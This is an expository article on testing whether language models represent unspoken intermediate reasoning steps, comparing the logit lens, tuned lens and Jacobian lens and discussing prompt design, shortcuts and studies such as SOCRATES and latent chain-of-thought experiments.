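# Testing whether a language model represents a concept before it answers, by ranking vocabulary words in its intermediate layers

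## What the test asks and how a hidden state is turned into words

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, and the calculation it does before each piece doesn't appear in the text. Researchers can examine that calculation partway through by taking a vector of numbers from one of the model's middle layers, scoring every entry in the model's vocabulary against it, and sorting the entries by score. If a word for an unspoken step of the reasoning ranks near the top, they take this as evidence that the model represented that step before it answered.

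A competent model continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". A person would get there by thinking of a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the text alone cannot show whether the model did the same. The model may instead have learned a direct association in training between web-spinning, legs and the number 8. The prompt comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models that found "spider" in their middle layers. An intermediate concept, such as "spider" here, is one that the model should have to work out on the way to its answer and that neither the prompt nor the answer contains.

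### From a prompt to a hidden state

A language model works with tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, mostly words or parts of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which the method was first used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each token position in a prompt, the model holds a vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. The vector initially encodes little more than the token at that position. It then passes through a series of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a second block, the MLP, transforms the result.

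Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting code and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of layer $k$'s attention and MLP blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. The value of the stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state, and hidden states are what the test examines. At one token per word, the spider prompt would give the largest GPT-2 eleven positions and 48 layers, hence 528 hidden states to look at.

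The choice of position matters because "spider" could appear at "webs", at "is", or at both. At the last word, "is", the vector starts as a code for "is", and information about webs and legs has to reach it through attention.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a prediction. A final normalization first brings the vector to a standard scale. The model then multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score is the inner product of its row with the normalized vector, so a token scores highly when the vector points in the direction of its row.

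### The logit lens

Nothing in the arithmetic prevents anyone from making those two moves early. Every hidden state has the same length as the final one, so the same formula applies at any layer:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

This is the logit lens. A logit is a score before it is converted into a probability. $W_U$ is the unembedding and $\text{norm}$ is the final normalization, both taken from the model without further training. A token's rank is its place in the list sorted by score, with rank 1 the highest. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if no later layer added anything to the stream. A readout, or lens, is any method that turns an intermediate hidden state into a ranked list of tokens. Some, such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, pass the state through an extra map first.

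Published versions of the formula differ slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), omits the normalization. In most recent models, the normalization divides the whole vector by its size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Omitting the learned factors can change the ranking of words, but omitting the division can't, because the division changes every score by the same proportion.

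A toy model with a five-word vocabulary and three layers shows the pattern the test is meant to detect. The scores are invented. Each cell gives a word's score at the last position, with its rank in brackets.

| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| web | 2.6 (1) | 1.2 (4) | 0.2 (5) |
| the | 1.9 (2) | 0.4 (5) | 0.9 (4) |
| spider | 0.7 (3) | 3.4 (1) | 1.1 (3) |
| 8 | 0.3 (4) | 2.1 (2) | 5.8 (1) |
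| 6 | 0.1 (5) | 1.5 (3) | 3.0 (2) |

Layer 3 is the last, so its column is the model's real output. Converted into probabilities, that column gives "8" more than 92 per cent and "spider" less than 1 per cent, below the wrong answer "6". Someone who saw only the output would have no reason to think of spiders, but the same calculation at layer 2 ranks "spider" first, with 63 per cent.

The stream is a sum, so each word's score is also a running total, apart from the shared rescaling. Part of what layer 2 added pointed along the row for "spider". By layer 3 this had become a problem, because whatever raises "spider" in the ranking also makes the model more likely to output "spider" when the answer should be "8". Later layers have to outweigh or cancel that contribution. Elhage and colleagues found hints of such cancelling in real models, where some neurons and attention heads seem to clear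 information from the stream by adding its negative.

Real models can show the same sequence. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" and used the Jacobian lens to track the ranks of the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, through the layers. All three were absent for roughly the first third of the model and then climbed together. They separated about seven tenths of the way through, where 21 reached rank 1 first and 42 followed a little later. 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

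### Where the method came from

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens by applying GPT-2's output step to its middle layers, and found that the results made sense. The test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top guesses were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then shallow guesses of the right part of speech or register, then better ones. After "model with 175", the top guess partway up was "million", but the model's final guess was a comma. The actual next word was "billion". The lens's guesses therefore converge on the model's output even when that output is wrong.

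The post also introduced the use of ranks. Looking only at the top guess in each layer ignores the rest of the list, so nostalgebraist took the token the model finally chose and plotted its rank at every earlier layer. By the middle of the network, that token was usually already among the top candidates, even when their order was still wrong. As the post points out, finding the right token in the top ten is informative because the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

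One of the examples there followed a sentence containing "plasma" with a near-repetition, so that "plasma" was again the obvious next word. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but at the position where it made the prediction, "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word kept a surprisingly good rank through the layers. A reader who looked only at the position of the prediction would have missed that the information was in the model throughout.

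All of this concerned the model's upcoming output. The spider test uses the same lens to track a word that the model is not going to say. Evidence that the lens tracks predictions well does not by itself show that it can detect an unspoken step.

### Why it might work, and why it need not

Part of the reason to expect this to work is how transformers are built and trained. Each layer only adds to the stream, so leaving most of the vector unchanged is easier than rewriting it. Training also usually penalizes large weights, and nostalgebraist argued that this favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep a direction's meaning stable from one layer to the next.

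The rest of the case comes from multi-step reasoning. A model can arrive at "spider" from webs, venom or a nursery rhyme, and may then need the number of legs, the diet or the Latin name. If each route left the concept in a different form, every later step would have to recognize all of those forms. With a single consistent direction, one layer can write the concept once and many later layers can read it. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason why a shared format would be useful. They also suggest two possible explanations for why the format might be made of words. A language model can only produce tokens, so a format that already lines up with the vocabulary needs the least translation at the end. Its inputs are also mostly words.

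These arguments give a reason for "spider" to have *some* consistent direction, but not for that direction to be close to the unembedding's row for the token "spider", as the logit lens requires. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the others free for storage. A model could keep "spider" in those other dimensions, where it would have little effect on the unembedding's output. This would even be an advantage, because the concept would be available to later layers without making the model more likely to say the word.

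nostalgebraist had made a related point with a thought experiment. Imagine a network that performs exactly GPT-2's computation, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way and then takes the rotation into account. No information is lost and the outputs are identical, but the lens would return gibberish at every layer except the last. The behaviour of a model therefore cannot guarantee that its hidden states are legible.

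John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia, takes the objection further in the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He argues that the stream's additive structure is no reason to assume the logit lens shows what a model is about to say, and that the lens has to be justified by its results. People often defend the lens on the grounds that the final state is a sum, so a vector added at layer 10 should still be there at the end for the unembedding to read. But changing the stream at layer 10 also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers respond non-linearly, so the final state is not simply the old one plus the added vector. A network without any residual connections can also be written as a sum over its layers, with a weight of zero on all but the last, and nobody treats that as a reason to decode its intermediate layers.

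The objection seems right, and users of the lens have largely accepted it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a practical survey, says the method's main limitation is its assumption that intermediate states share a space with the output vocabulary. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, notes that training never prepares the middle layers for the unembedding, and uses readings only from the last ten layers, where the output was legible. But if the architecture doesn't require "spider" to appear in the ranking, then its appearance there needs to be explained by something about the model. We can conclude much less from its absence, because the model may represent the concept in a form that the lens cannot read.

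### Three things that "represents" can mean

If "spider" reaches rank 1 in a middle layer, saying that the model "represents" the spider could mean at least three things, and these claims differ greatly in strength.

The weakest of the three claims is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a stated method can recover it from the hidden state. A high rank directly establishes only this claim. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which uses the logit lens to look for intermediate results in transformers that reuse their layers, makes the same distinction. In that study, a high score shows that the hidden state aligns with a value under the model's own output step. The study also uses interventions, because the score alone cannot show that later computation depends on the value.

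A different claim is that the model is disposed to say the word if asked. This concerns other continuations of the text, in which someone asks what animal the model has in mind. Gurnee and colleagues call such content verbalizable, and they built the Jacobian lens to find it. One of their experiments shows that the disposition can depend on where the model is in its reply. They told a model that someone might have planted a thought in its internal states, added the vector for "lightning" to the hidden states of the user's message, and asked what it noticed. The model did not say "lightning" until the point in its reply where the answer belonged.

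The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept, meaning that changing the concept's representation changes the output in the way the concept implies. If the model uses "spider" to reach the answer "8", then replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" should change the answer to "6", and in Claude it did.

A concept can be decodable from a hidden state, and the model can be able to report it, without the answer depending on it. This could happen in the model that has learned a direct association between web-spinning, legs and 8. Text about webs often mentions spiders, so "spider" might well rank high in its middle layers as a by-product, and the model would probably say "spider" if someone asked which animal the question meant. Yet erasing "spider" from the hidden state would leave the "8" in place, because the model did not use the concept to reach its answer. Barez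 and colleagues make the general point that a state can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these tools for non-specialists, warns that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

A good rank for "spider" is evidence that the model represents the concept, but it doesn't show whether the model would report that concept or needed it to count the legs. The rest of the text describes separate tests of these three claims.

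## Choosing questions whose hidden step is known

An experimenter can score the test only on questions where the hidden step is clear in advance. If a question refers to an animal that spins webs, the expected word is clearly "spider", but a question that looks just as good can give a misleading result. The expected word can rank high in a model that took no hidden step, or low in a model that took the step if the model's vocabulary has no single word for the concept.

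Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts to avoid such problems. In each prompt, the expected concept is absent from the input, differs from the predicted output and has a name that fits in one token. They also chose one token position in each prompt at which to look for the concept. Researchers who study multi-step questions also require the model to answer correctly without writing out its reasoning.

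### What makes an item fair

If the question contains the word "spider", attention can copy it to later positions. A high rank would then show only that the model had read the word. A word in the answer will also rise in the ranking, whether or not the model used it as a step, because the logit lens tracks upcoming output well.

Translations can break the first condition unnoticed. An undated web tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, gives Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). Its main result is that the English words "season" and "summer" rank near the top in the middle layers. But both are translations of words in the prompt, so a model that had merely recognized "saison" and "été" would produce the same result. The model also gets the question wrong, giving "année" (year) a probability of 67 per cent and "automne" (autumn)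 about 2 per cent. The example shows that the lens can read French input as English words, but it provides very little evidence about a hidden step.

A test can legitimately look for a word from the prompt if the prompt also includes the alternative. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a series of past choices between A and B, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching. The lens ranked words like "repeat" highly in the happy version and words like "switch" highly in the sad one. Simply repeating the prompt can't explain that difference, because both strategies were in it.

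Requiring a correct answer matters mostly when the concept fails to appear. If "spider" is missing and the model gives the wrong number of legs, the lens may have missed the concept, or the model may never have identified the animal. It also helps to check the component facts separately, by asking which animal spins webs and how many legs a spider has. A model that writes "spiders have eight legs" before its answer can get the concept from its own text, so it has less need to represent it internally. Models trained to follow instructions often write such steps by default, so the experimenter has to suppress them.

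The hidden step must be a single token because the readout has one entry per vocabulary token. On a question whose hidden step was "photosynthesis", the Jacobian lens could at best give "phot". On a transcript about blackmail it gave "black", which a reader would have to recognize as the start of a longer word. Vocabularies differ between models, so a concept that is one token in one model may be several in another. A space before the word can also matter, since many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without it. The one-token condition excludes most people's full names and many technical terms, so a good result on one-token concepts may not carry over to longer ones.

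The last condition is to fix the reading position before looking. Someone who searches all 528 hidden states of the spider prompt is much more likely to find a match by chance than someone who reads one position. Choosing that position is hard because the right one can differ between networks. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan trained two kinds of looped transformer, a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. In one kind, the logit lens recovered the current entity with perfect accuracy at the marker before the answer, but rarely at the positions of the relations. In the other, each entity became readable at the position of its own relation. Someone who read only the marker before the answer would probably have missed most of the steps in the second network. A sensible compromise is to find the position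 on a few trial prompts and then test it on new ones.

### The six prompt sets

The multihop set contains questions like the one about the spider, where the model has to combine two facts. In another example, the answer is "red" and the hidden step is "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues found "color" in the readout first, then "Mars", then "red".

In the multilingual set, the hidden word is in a different language from the answer. When the model is asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answers 大 ("big"), and the readout from its intermediate layers contains the English words "opposite" and "big". The order-of-operations set uses multi-step arithmetic problems, such as the calculation of 49 described earlier.

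The poetry set tests planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model has to write a second line that rhymes. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." As their names suggest, the typo set tests for the intended word behind a misspelling, and the association set tests for a concept that a text brings to mind. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which Gurnee and colleagues used in a separate experiment, brings France to mind.

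These six sets don't all test the same ability, so a high average over them would mix evidence about several. In the multihop and arithmetic items, the hidden concept is an intermediate result that differs in meaning from the answer. In the Chinese example, "big" is the answer in another language. Finding the planned rhyme early is good evidence that the model plans ahead, but that word does appear in the output a few words later.

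An advantage of the poetry and association sets is that Gurnee and colleagues read them at a position where the model's next token is uninformative (a line break for poetry and a full stop for association). A lens that only predicts the next token will not find the hidden concept there, so a hit is harder to explain as upcoming output.

Whether a set is fair also depends on the model. The web tutorial ran all six sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B, and both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens showed very little on the poetry and association sets. A model of that size may not plan its rhymes, in which case neither lens could have detected a plan.

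### Shortcuts

A question can meet all of these conditions and still not require the hidden step. For example, "The capital of the country where champagne is made is" is meant to lead the model from champagne to France and then to Paris. But the model could answer correctly without using France. Champagne and Paris often appear together in text, so it could have learned to connect them directly. It could also have learned that "Paris" is a common answer to questions about capitals.

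Shortcuts can cause both false misses and false successes. If the model goes straight from champagne to Paris and "France" doesn't appear in the readout, the experimenter will count a miss for the lens, even though the lens correctly showed that the model skipped the step. If "France" does appear, but only as a by-product, the experimenter will count a success for a step the model didn't need. Either result is clear only when the question has no shortcut the model can use.

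### Measuring recall of the middle step

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study to apply the logit lens to this problem. The researchers used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the hidden step is Stevie Wonder. They generated 45,595 such prompts of 52 types from the public database Wikidata and tested the three sizes of Llama-2, an open model family Meta released in 2023.

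They measure the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the hidden name, here "Stevie", at the last token of the phrase describing the person. Using only the first token avoids the problem of names that span several tokens, but the score can't distinguish Stevie Wonder from Stevie Nicks.

A single score means little because some common names score highly whatever the prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore compared pairs of prompts. In some pairs, they replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", so that the phrase no longer described Stevie Wonder. In others, they kept the song but changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They counted how often "Stevie" scored higher with the original phrase. If the change had no systematic effect on the score, this would happen half the time.

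| Llama-2 size | Original scores higher than with another song | Original scores higher than with another relation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 64% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 76% |

Each figure comes from the layer where the effect was strongest. The comparison with another relation seems more convincing. The title "Superstition" alone might evoke Stevie Wonder, and a model that responded only to the title would do well against "Thriller" but no better than chance when the title stayed the same. The layer also matters. In the smallest model, the 71 per cent came from layer 31, the last layer counting from 0, where the score is just the probability the model assigns to "Stevie" as the next word. The 63 per cent came from layer 20, well before the output.

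Finding the name does not show that the model went on to use it, so Yang and colleagues also tested for use. They compared the model's full set of output probabilities for the two-step prompt with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Then they calculated whether nudging the hidden state towards a higher score for "Stevie" would bring the two outputs closer. At the best layer, this happened for 64, 65 and 61 per cent of prompts in the three models, from smallest to largest. Chance was again 50 per cent, which a test on a model with random weights confirmed.

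Only the evidence for the first step grew with model size. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Results also varied widely between types of question. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests more than 64 per cent of the time, the rate expected if each test independently succeeded on 80 per cent of prompts. Yang and colleagues thought their figures might be too low, because they intervened at a single layer and the model might retrieve the same information by other routes.

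That defence is reasonable, but the study did not guard against shortcuts. If a singer's song and the singer's mother often appear in the same article in the training text, the model may give the mother's name without first identifying the singer.

### A dataset without shortcuts

Later that year, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove such questions. They distinguished two kinds of shortcut. A subject-object shortcut links the question's starting point to the answer, such as champagne to Paris. A relation-object shortcut links the question's wording to a frequent answer, such as "the capital" to Paris.

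To avoid subject-object shortcuts, they looked for pairs of well-known facts that people rarely mention together. They excluded questions whose starting name is directly linked to the answer, and questions whose starting name reveals the hidden step, as "University of Washington" does for the United States. One question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The hidden step is 1984 and the answer is the United States. This question would fail their own criteria, since Johansson was also born in the United States and a model could connect the two directly.

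They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and kept a question only if its starting point and its answer never appeared in the same document, under any of their alternative names. This left 7,232 questions, which form the SOCRATES dataset. The search could only approximate what most commercial models had seen, because their training data is secret, but a further check with Google Search supported its results.

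Relation-object shortcuts depend on the model, so Yang and colleagues removed them during testing. They asked each model the same question with the specific information taken out, for example which country hosted the Olympics in the year "the person" was born. If the model still gave the right answer, they discarded the item as guessable. They also discarded answers in which the model wrote out the hidden step or listed several candidates. They then took the remaining questions for which the model could supply each fact separately, and measured the share it answered correctly.

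They tested 41 models. The best, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on only 7.6 and 8.4 per cent of questions. With written reasoning, GPT-4o reached 92.8 per cent. When the hidden step was a country, the two models succeeded on 84.5 and 82.6 per cent, compared with 5.7 and 6.7 per cent when it was a year. The low overall figures therefore mostly reflect the models' poor results on questions with a year as the hidden step, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 in the dataset. Only 166 have a country as the hidden step, because the search removed most questions of other types.

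The average success rate was about three times as high on a comparison set that had nearly the same mix of question types but had not been filtered to remove shortcuts. The team also examined Compositional Celebrities, an earlier dataset of two-step questions. In 85 per cent of its items, the celebrity and the answer appeared together at least once in one large public training collection. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100 per cent.

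Yang and colleagues also examined Mistral 7B with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt so that the model puts it into words. This revealed the hidden step more often for countries than for years, in line with the success rates. In OLMo 7B, whose complete training data is public, they could fully rule out training sequences that contained both the starting point and the answer. Of the 110 questions for which the model knew both facts, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training without having been trained on such a sequence. In 12 of these, it learned the separate facts before the combination. The number is small, but it shows that genuine two-step recall can arise from ordinary training.

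Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their success rates don't show what current models can do, but the point about question design still applies. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) gives another reason for care, because it finds that models don't always work through a chain strictly in layer order. Through the accumulated context, a fact from a later step can become available at the last token without the earlier fact having appeared first. The study describes this as an intuition-like signal for choosing an answer, and found that it influenced the prediction more in weaker models and on longer chains. A model may therefore use a shortcut alongside a genuine chain of steps on the same question.

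The spider question is a poor one by the standards of SOCRATES, because web-spinning and eight legs must appear together in many documents. It is still useful because exchanging "spider" for "ant" affects Claude's answer in a way that a direct link from webs to 8 would not predict. Filtering out such questions is most useful when an experimenter can't intervene or wants to interpret a concept's absence.

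### English words in the middle of non-English tasks

The multilingual set raises a different question, about what a word in the readout stands for. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues studied this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), using Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. They gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations and had it supply the Chinese for a fifth, such as 花 for "fleur" ("flower"). They also had it repeat Chinese words and fill in missing words in Chinese sentences.

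They used 139 single-token Chinese words whose English translations were also single tokens, so they could read both probabilities directly from the lens. For German, French and Russian, they discarded any word that began with the same token as its English translation, because a high score for that token could have counted for either language.

On the translation and fill-in tasks, neither the Chinese nor the English word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and rose sharply over the last five layers. All three model sizes showed this pattern. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together, although in the other languages English still came first.

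One explanation is that the model translates "fleur" into "flower", and then "flower" into 花. The other is that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The lens turns every hidden state into a ranking of tokens, so a language-free concept of a flower will show up as the nearest word. That word would usually be English, because so much of the training data is in English.

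Wendler and colleagues preferred the second explanation. They examined the geometry of the hidden states without the lens and concluded that the middle layers use a concept space partly at right angles to the directions that encode particular tokens. The states move into the region of the output language only near the end. Ranking words could not have distinguished the two explanations, because both predict "flower" in the middle layers and 花 at the end.

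The same doubt applies to the Chinese antonym question in the set by Gurnee and colleagues. They report that exchanging the English directions for "big" and "long" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long", and say that the model in some sense "thinks in English". The exchange shows that the model uses those directions, but they could equally represent concepts of size and length that lie near the English words. For this test, it is best to treat a high rank for "big" as evidence for the concept, without making any claim about the language.

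### Tasks where every intermediate value is known

With factual questions, the experimenter assumes that spider or France is the natural middle step. Artificial tasks remove much of that guesswork, because a fixed rule determines every intermediate value. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a rule from modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division counts. The model receives a series of numbers. It multiplies the current value by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

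$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

With the inputs 3, 20 and 7, the first value is 3. The second value is the hidden step: 3 × 20 + 1 = 61, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 50. The third value is the answer: 11 × 7 + 1 = 78, which leaves a remainder of 28.

Liang and Pan studied networks that use latent chain of thought, which means the networks do their intermediate work in vectors instead of written words. They trained a small three-layer transformer with a method called CODI. The same network learns both to write out every step, as a teacher, and to answer after a fixed number of wordless positions, as a student. Training also pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

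On two-step problems, the logit lens found the hidden value at all six wordless positions. Averaged over all layers and test problems, its probability there ranged from 36 to 71 per cent. A probe, a classifier trained to detect the last input number, could not find that number at the wordless positions but found it clearly at the answer. So the network computed the hidden value at the wordless positions and combined it with the last number only at the end. On three-step problems, both hidden values were present.

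Some readable copies of the hidden value mattered more than others. Liang and Pan changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the correct hidden states at one position at a time. Restoring the first wordless position recovered about 80 per cent of the answers, and restoring the second recovered about 70 per cent in the earlier layers. Restoring later positions recovered none, although the hidden value was still readable there.

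On problems with four or more steps, however, only the last hidden value, or sometimes the last two, was reliably readable, even when there were 31 steps. The earlier values seemed to be missing altogether, and neither the lens nor the probes could find them in order, although the network could still do the task.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each step destroys. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder modulo 50 turns fifty possible values into five, so ten different values lead to each result. Any multiplier that shares a factor with 50 also merges values, and 29 of the 49 possible inputs share one. Their formula implies that on a long problem, fewer than one step, on average, follows the most recent loss of information. The network can therefore use just the last few numbers and a rough summary of the early inputs. This is also a shortcut, but it comes from the arithmetic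 rather than from words appearing together in text.

To test the explanation, the researchers changed the modulus. With a prime modulus such as 41, no step destroys information, so every earlier input still matters. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last hidden value disappeared from the readout. Its absence is ambiguous by itself, because a network that fails the task may never have computed the value. But a second task without arithmetic, in which the researchers directly controlled how many steps lost information, produced the same contrast, which makes the explanation more persuasive.

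These are tiny networks trained on a single task, and practice in writing out the steps during training seems to have made their hidden values readable. The readable values disappeared when Liang and Pan removed both the written steps and the matching of hidden states from training, but remained when they removed only the matching.

Intermediate values can be legible without such practice. The looped transformers in *Beyond the Training Horizon* learned only from final answers, yet the logit lens could still track their intermediate entities, even on chains longer than any in training. But those networks also reached some correct answers without representing every intermediate state. If a task can be solved that way, the lens may find no intermediate value because the network skipped the step.

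## Choosing how to read the hidden state

The logit lens can miss "spider" even when the middle layers store the concept, because they may store it in a different direction from the one the unembedding responds to. Two other readouts are meant to correct for this by applying a matrix to the hidden state before the unembedding. The tuned lens uses a matrix trained to match the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens uses a matrix computed from how the final states respond to small changes earlier in the model. On questions with an unspoken step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer, while the Jacobian lens tends to show the step, so the choice of readout can determine the test result.

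### The tuned lens

Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin recount in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), that work showed that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The remedy was to learn a separate correction for each layer:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \, \text{norm}\big((I + A_\ell)\,h_\ell + b_\ell\big).$$

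Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, $A_\ell$ is a learned matrix, and $b_\ell$ is a learned constant vector. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector is called an affine map. If $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are both zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Training can start from these zero values, as it does in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones.

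To train the lens, one runs ordinary, unlabeled text through the model. At each position, the lens computes probabilities from the intermediate state, and the model produces its own at the end. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the KL divergence between the two, which measures how far apart they are and is zero when they are identical. The model's weights stay fixed.

This target is a poor fit for the spider test. At the last word of the prompt, a competent model's final probabilities are nearly all on "8". A lens that ranked "spider" first there would be wrong by its training objective, and further training would push "spider" down. The lens can also learn shortcuts. If a hidden state indicates only that the answer is a number of legs, a lens trained on enough text can raise "8" and "4" from that alone, several layers before the model has identified the animal.

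### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who published the Jacobian lens in July 2026, started from how a hidden state causally affects the model's final states. A very small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would pass through the remaining layers to the final state at the same position and, through attention, to the final states at later positions. For each later position $t'$, a table of derivatives called a Jacobian matrix describes this effect. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much coordinate $i$ of the final state changes per unit change in coordinate $j$ of the hidden state.

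A Jacobian holds only for one text and one pair of positions. The lens uses the average of many:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},$$

where $L$ is the last layer. The lens multiplies the hidden state by this matrix before the usual output step:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The average covers the positions where the change is made, the positions the change affects (the same one and all later ones), and a collection of texts. By default, the collection is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. This gives one square matrix per layer, which is computed once and can be used on any prompt. Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens.

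The averaging separates a direction's general effect from its effect in a particular context. Strengthening "spider" would mostly raise the probability of "8" in the spider prompt, but it might raise "bite" in a story about a hiker or "thread" in an article about silk. In all three cases, the model also becomes somewhat more likely to say "spider" at some point, so this effect should remain after averaging.

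Each token then has a lens vector, a direction in the state space of layer $\ell$. Apart from the learned factors in the normalization, this vector is the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the token's score as the inner product of the hidden state with this vector, divided by a number that is the same for every token. The division doesn't change the ranking, so a token ranks highly when the hidden state points along its lens vector.

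A model with two-dimensional states and two words shows the difference. Let the unembedding's row for "the" be $(1, 0)$ and its row for "spider" be $(0, 1)$, and let the hidden state be $(1, 0)$. Suppose the later layers exchange the two axes, so that

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit lens scores the hidden state directly, giving "the" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens applies $J$ first, which swaps the scores and ranks "spider" first. In this layer, "spider" lies on the axis that represents "the" at the output. This is a small version of the network with arbitrary rotations that nostalgebraist imagined, and the Jacobian lens would read such a network correctly.

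It does so only if the later layers treat the direction the same way in every text. If they swapped the two axes in half of all texts and left them unchanged in the other half, every entry of the averaged matrix would be one half. The state $(1, 0)$ would become $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the two words would tie, even though the later layers would map the state to only one word in any single text.

### Later positions

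The tuned lens covers only the next token, whereas the Jacobian lens also includes effects on later tokens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why this should help. Models retrieve facts about Jordan, such as basketball and Chicago, at the word "Jordan", before they process "plays the sport of". "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but could plausibly appear a little later, so a readout that includes later effects is more likely to find it at "Jordan".

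It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from later positions. Gurnee and colleagues tried several versions of the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one restricted to the present position and one to later positions, and got fairly consistent results. Nanda reads the same comparison as showing that present-position versions only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that later positions therefore explain most of the gap.

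Yan, Ding and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) report contrary evidence in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They rebuilt the lens for the open model Qwen3-8B, ran it on the six prompt sets, and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the hidden concept reached the top ten. The standard lens averaged 18.7 combinations, compared with 17.1 using only present-position effects and 15.0 using only later-position effects. In that model, then, the lens keeps most of its performance without later positions. However, the two groups measured different things on different models, and counting every layer and position probably favours late layers, where all lenses work.

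Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. When they averaged only the largest 20 per cent, the count rose to 22.1. It rose on every set except multihop, the one most like the spider question.

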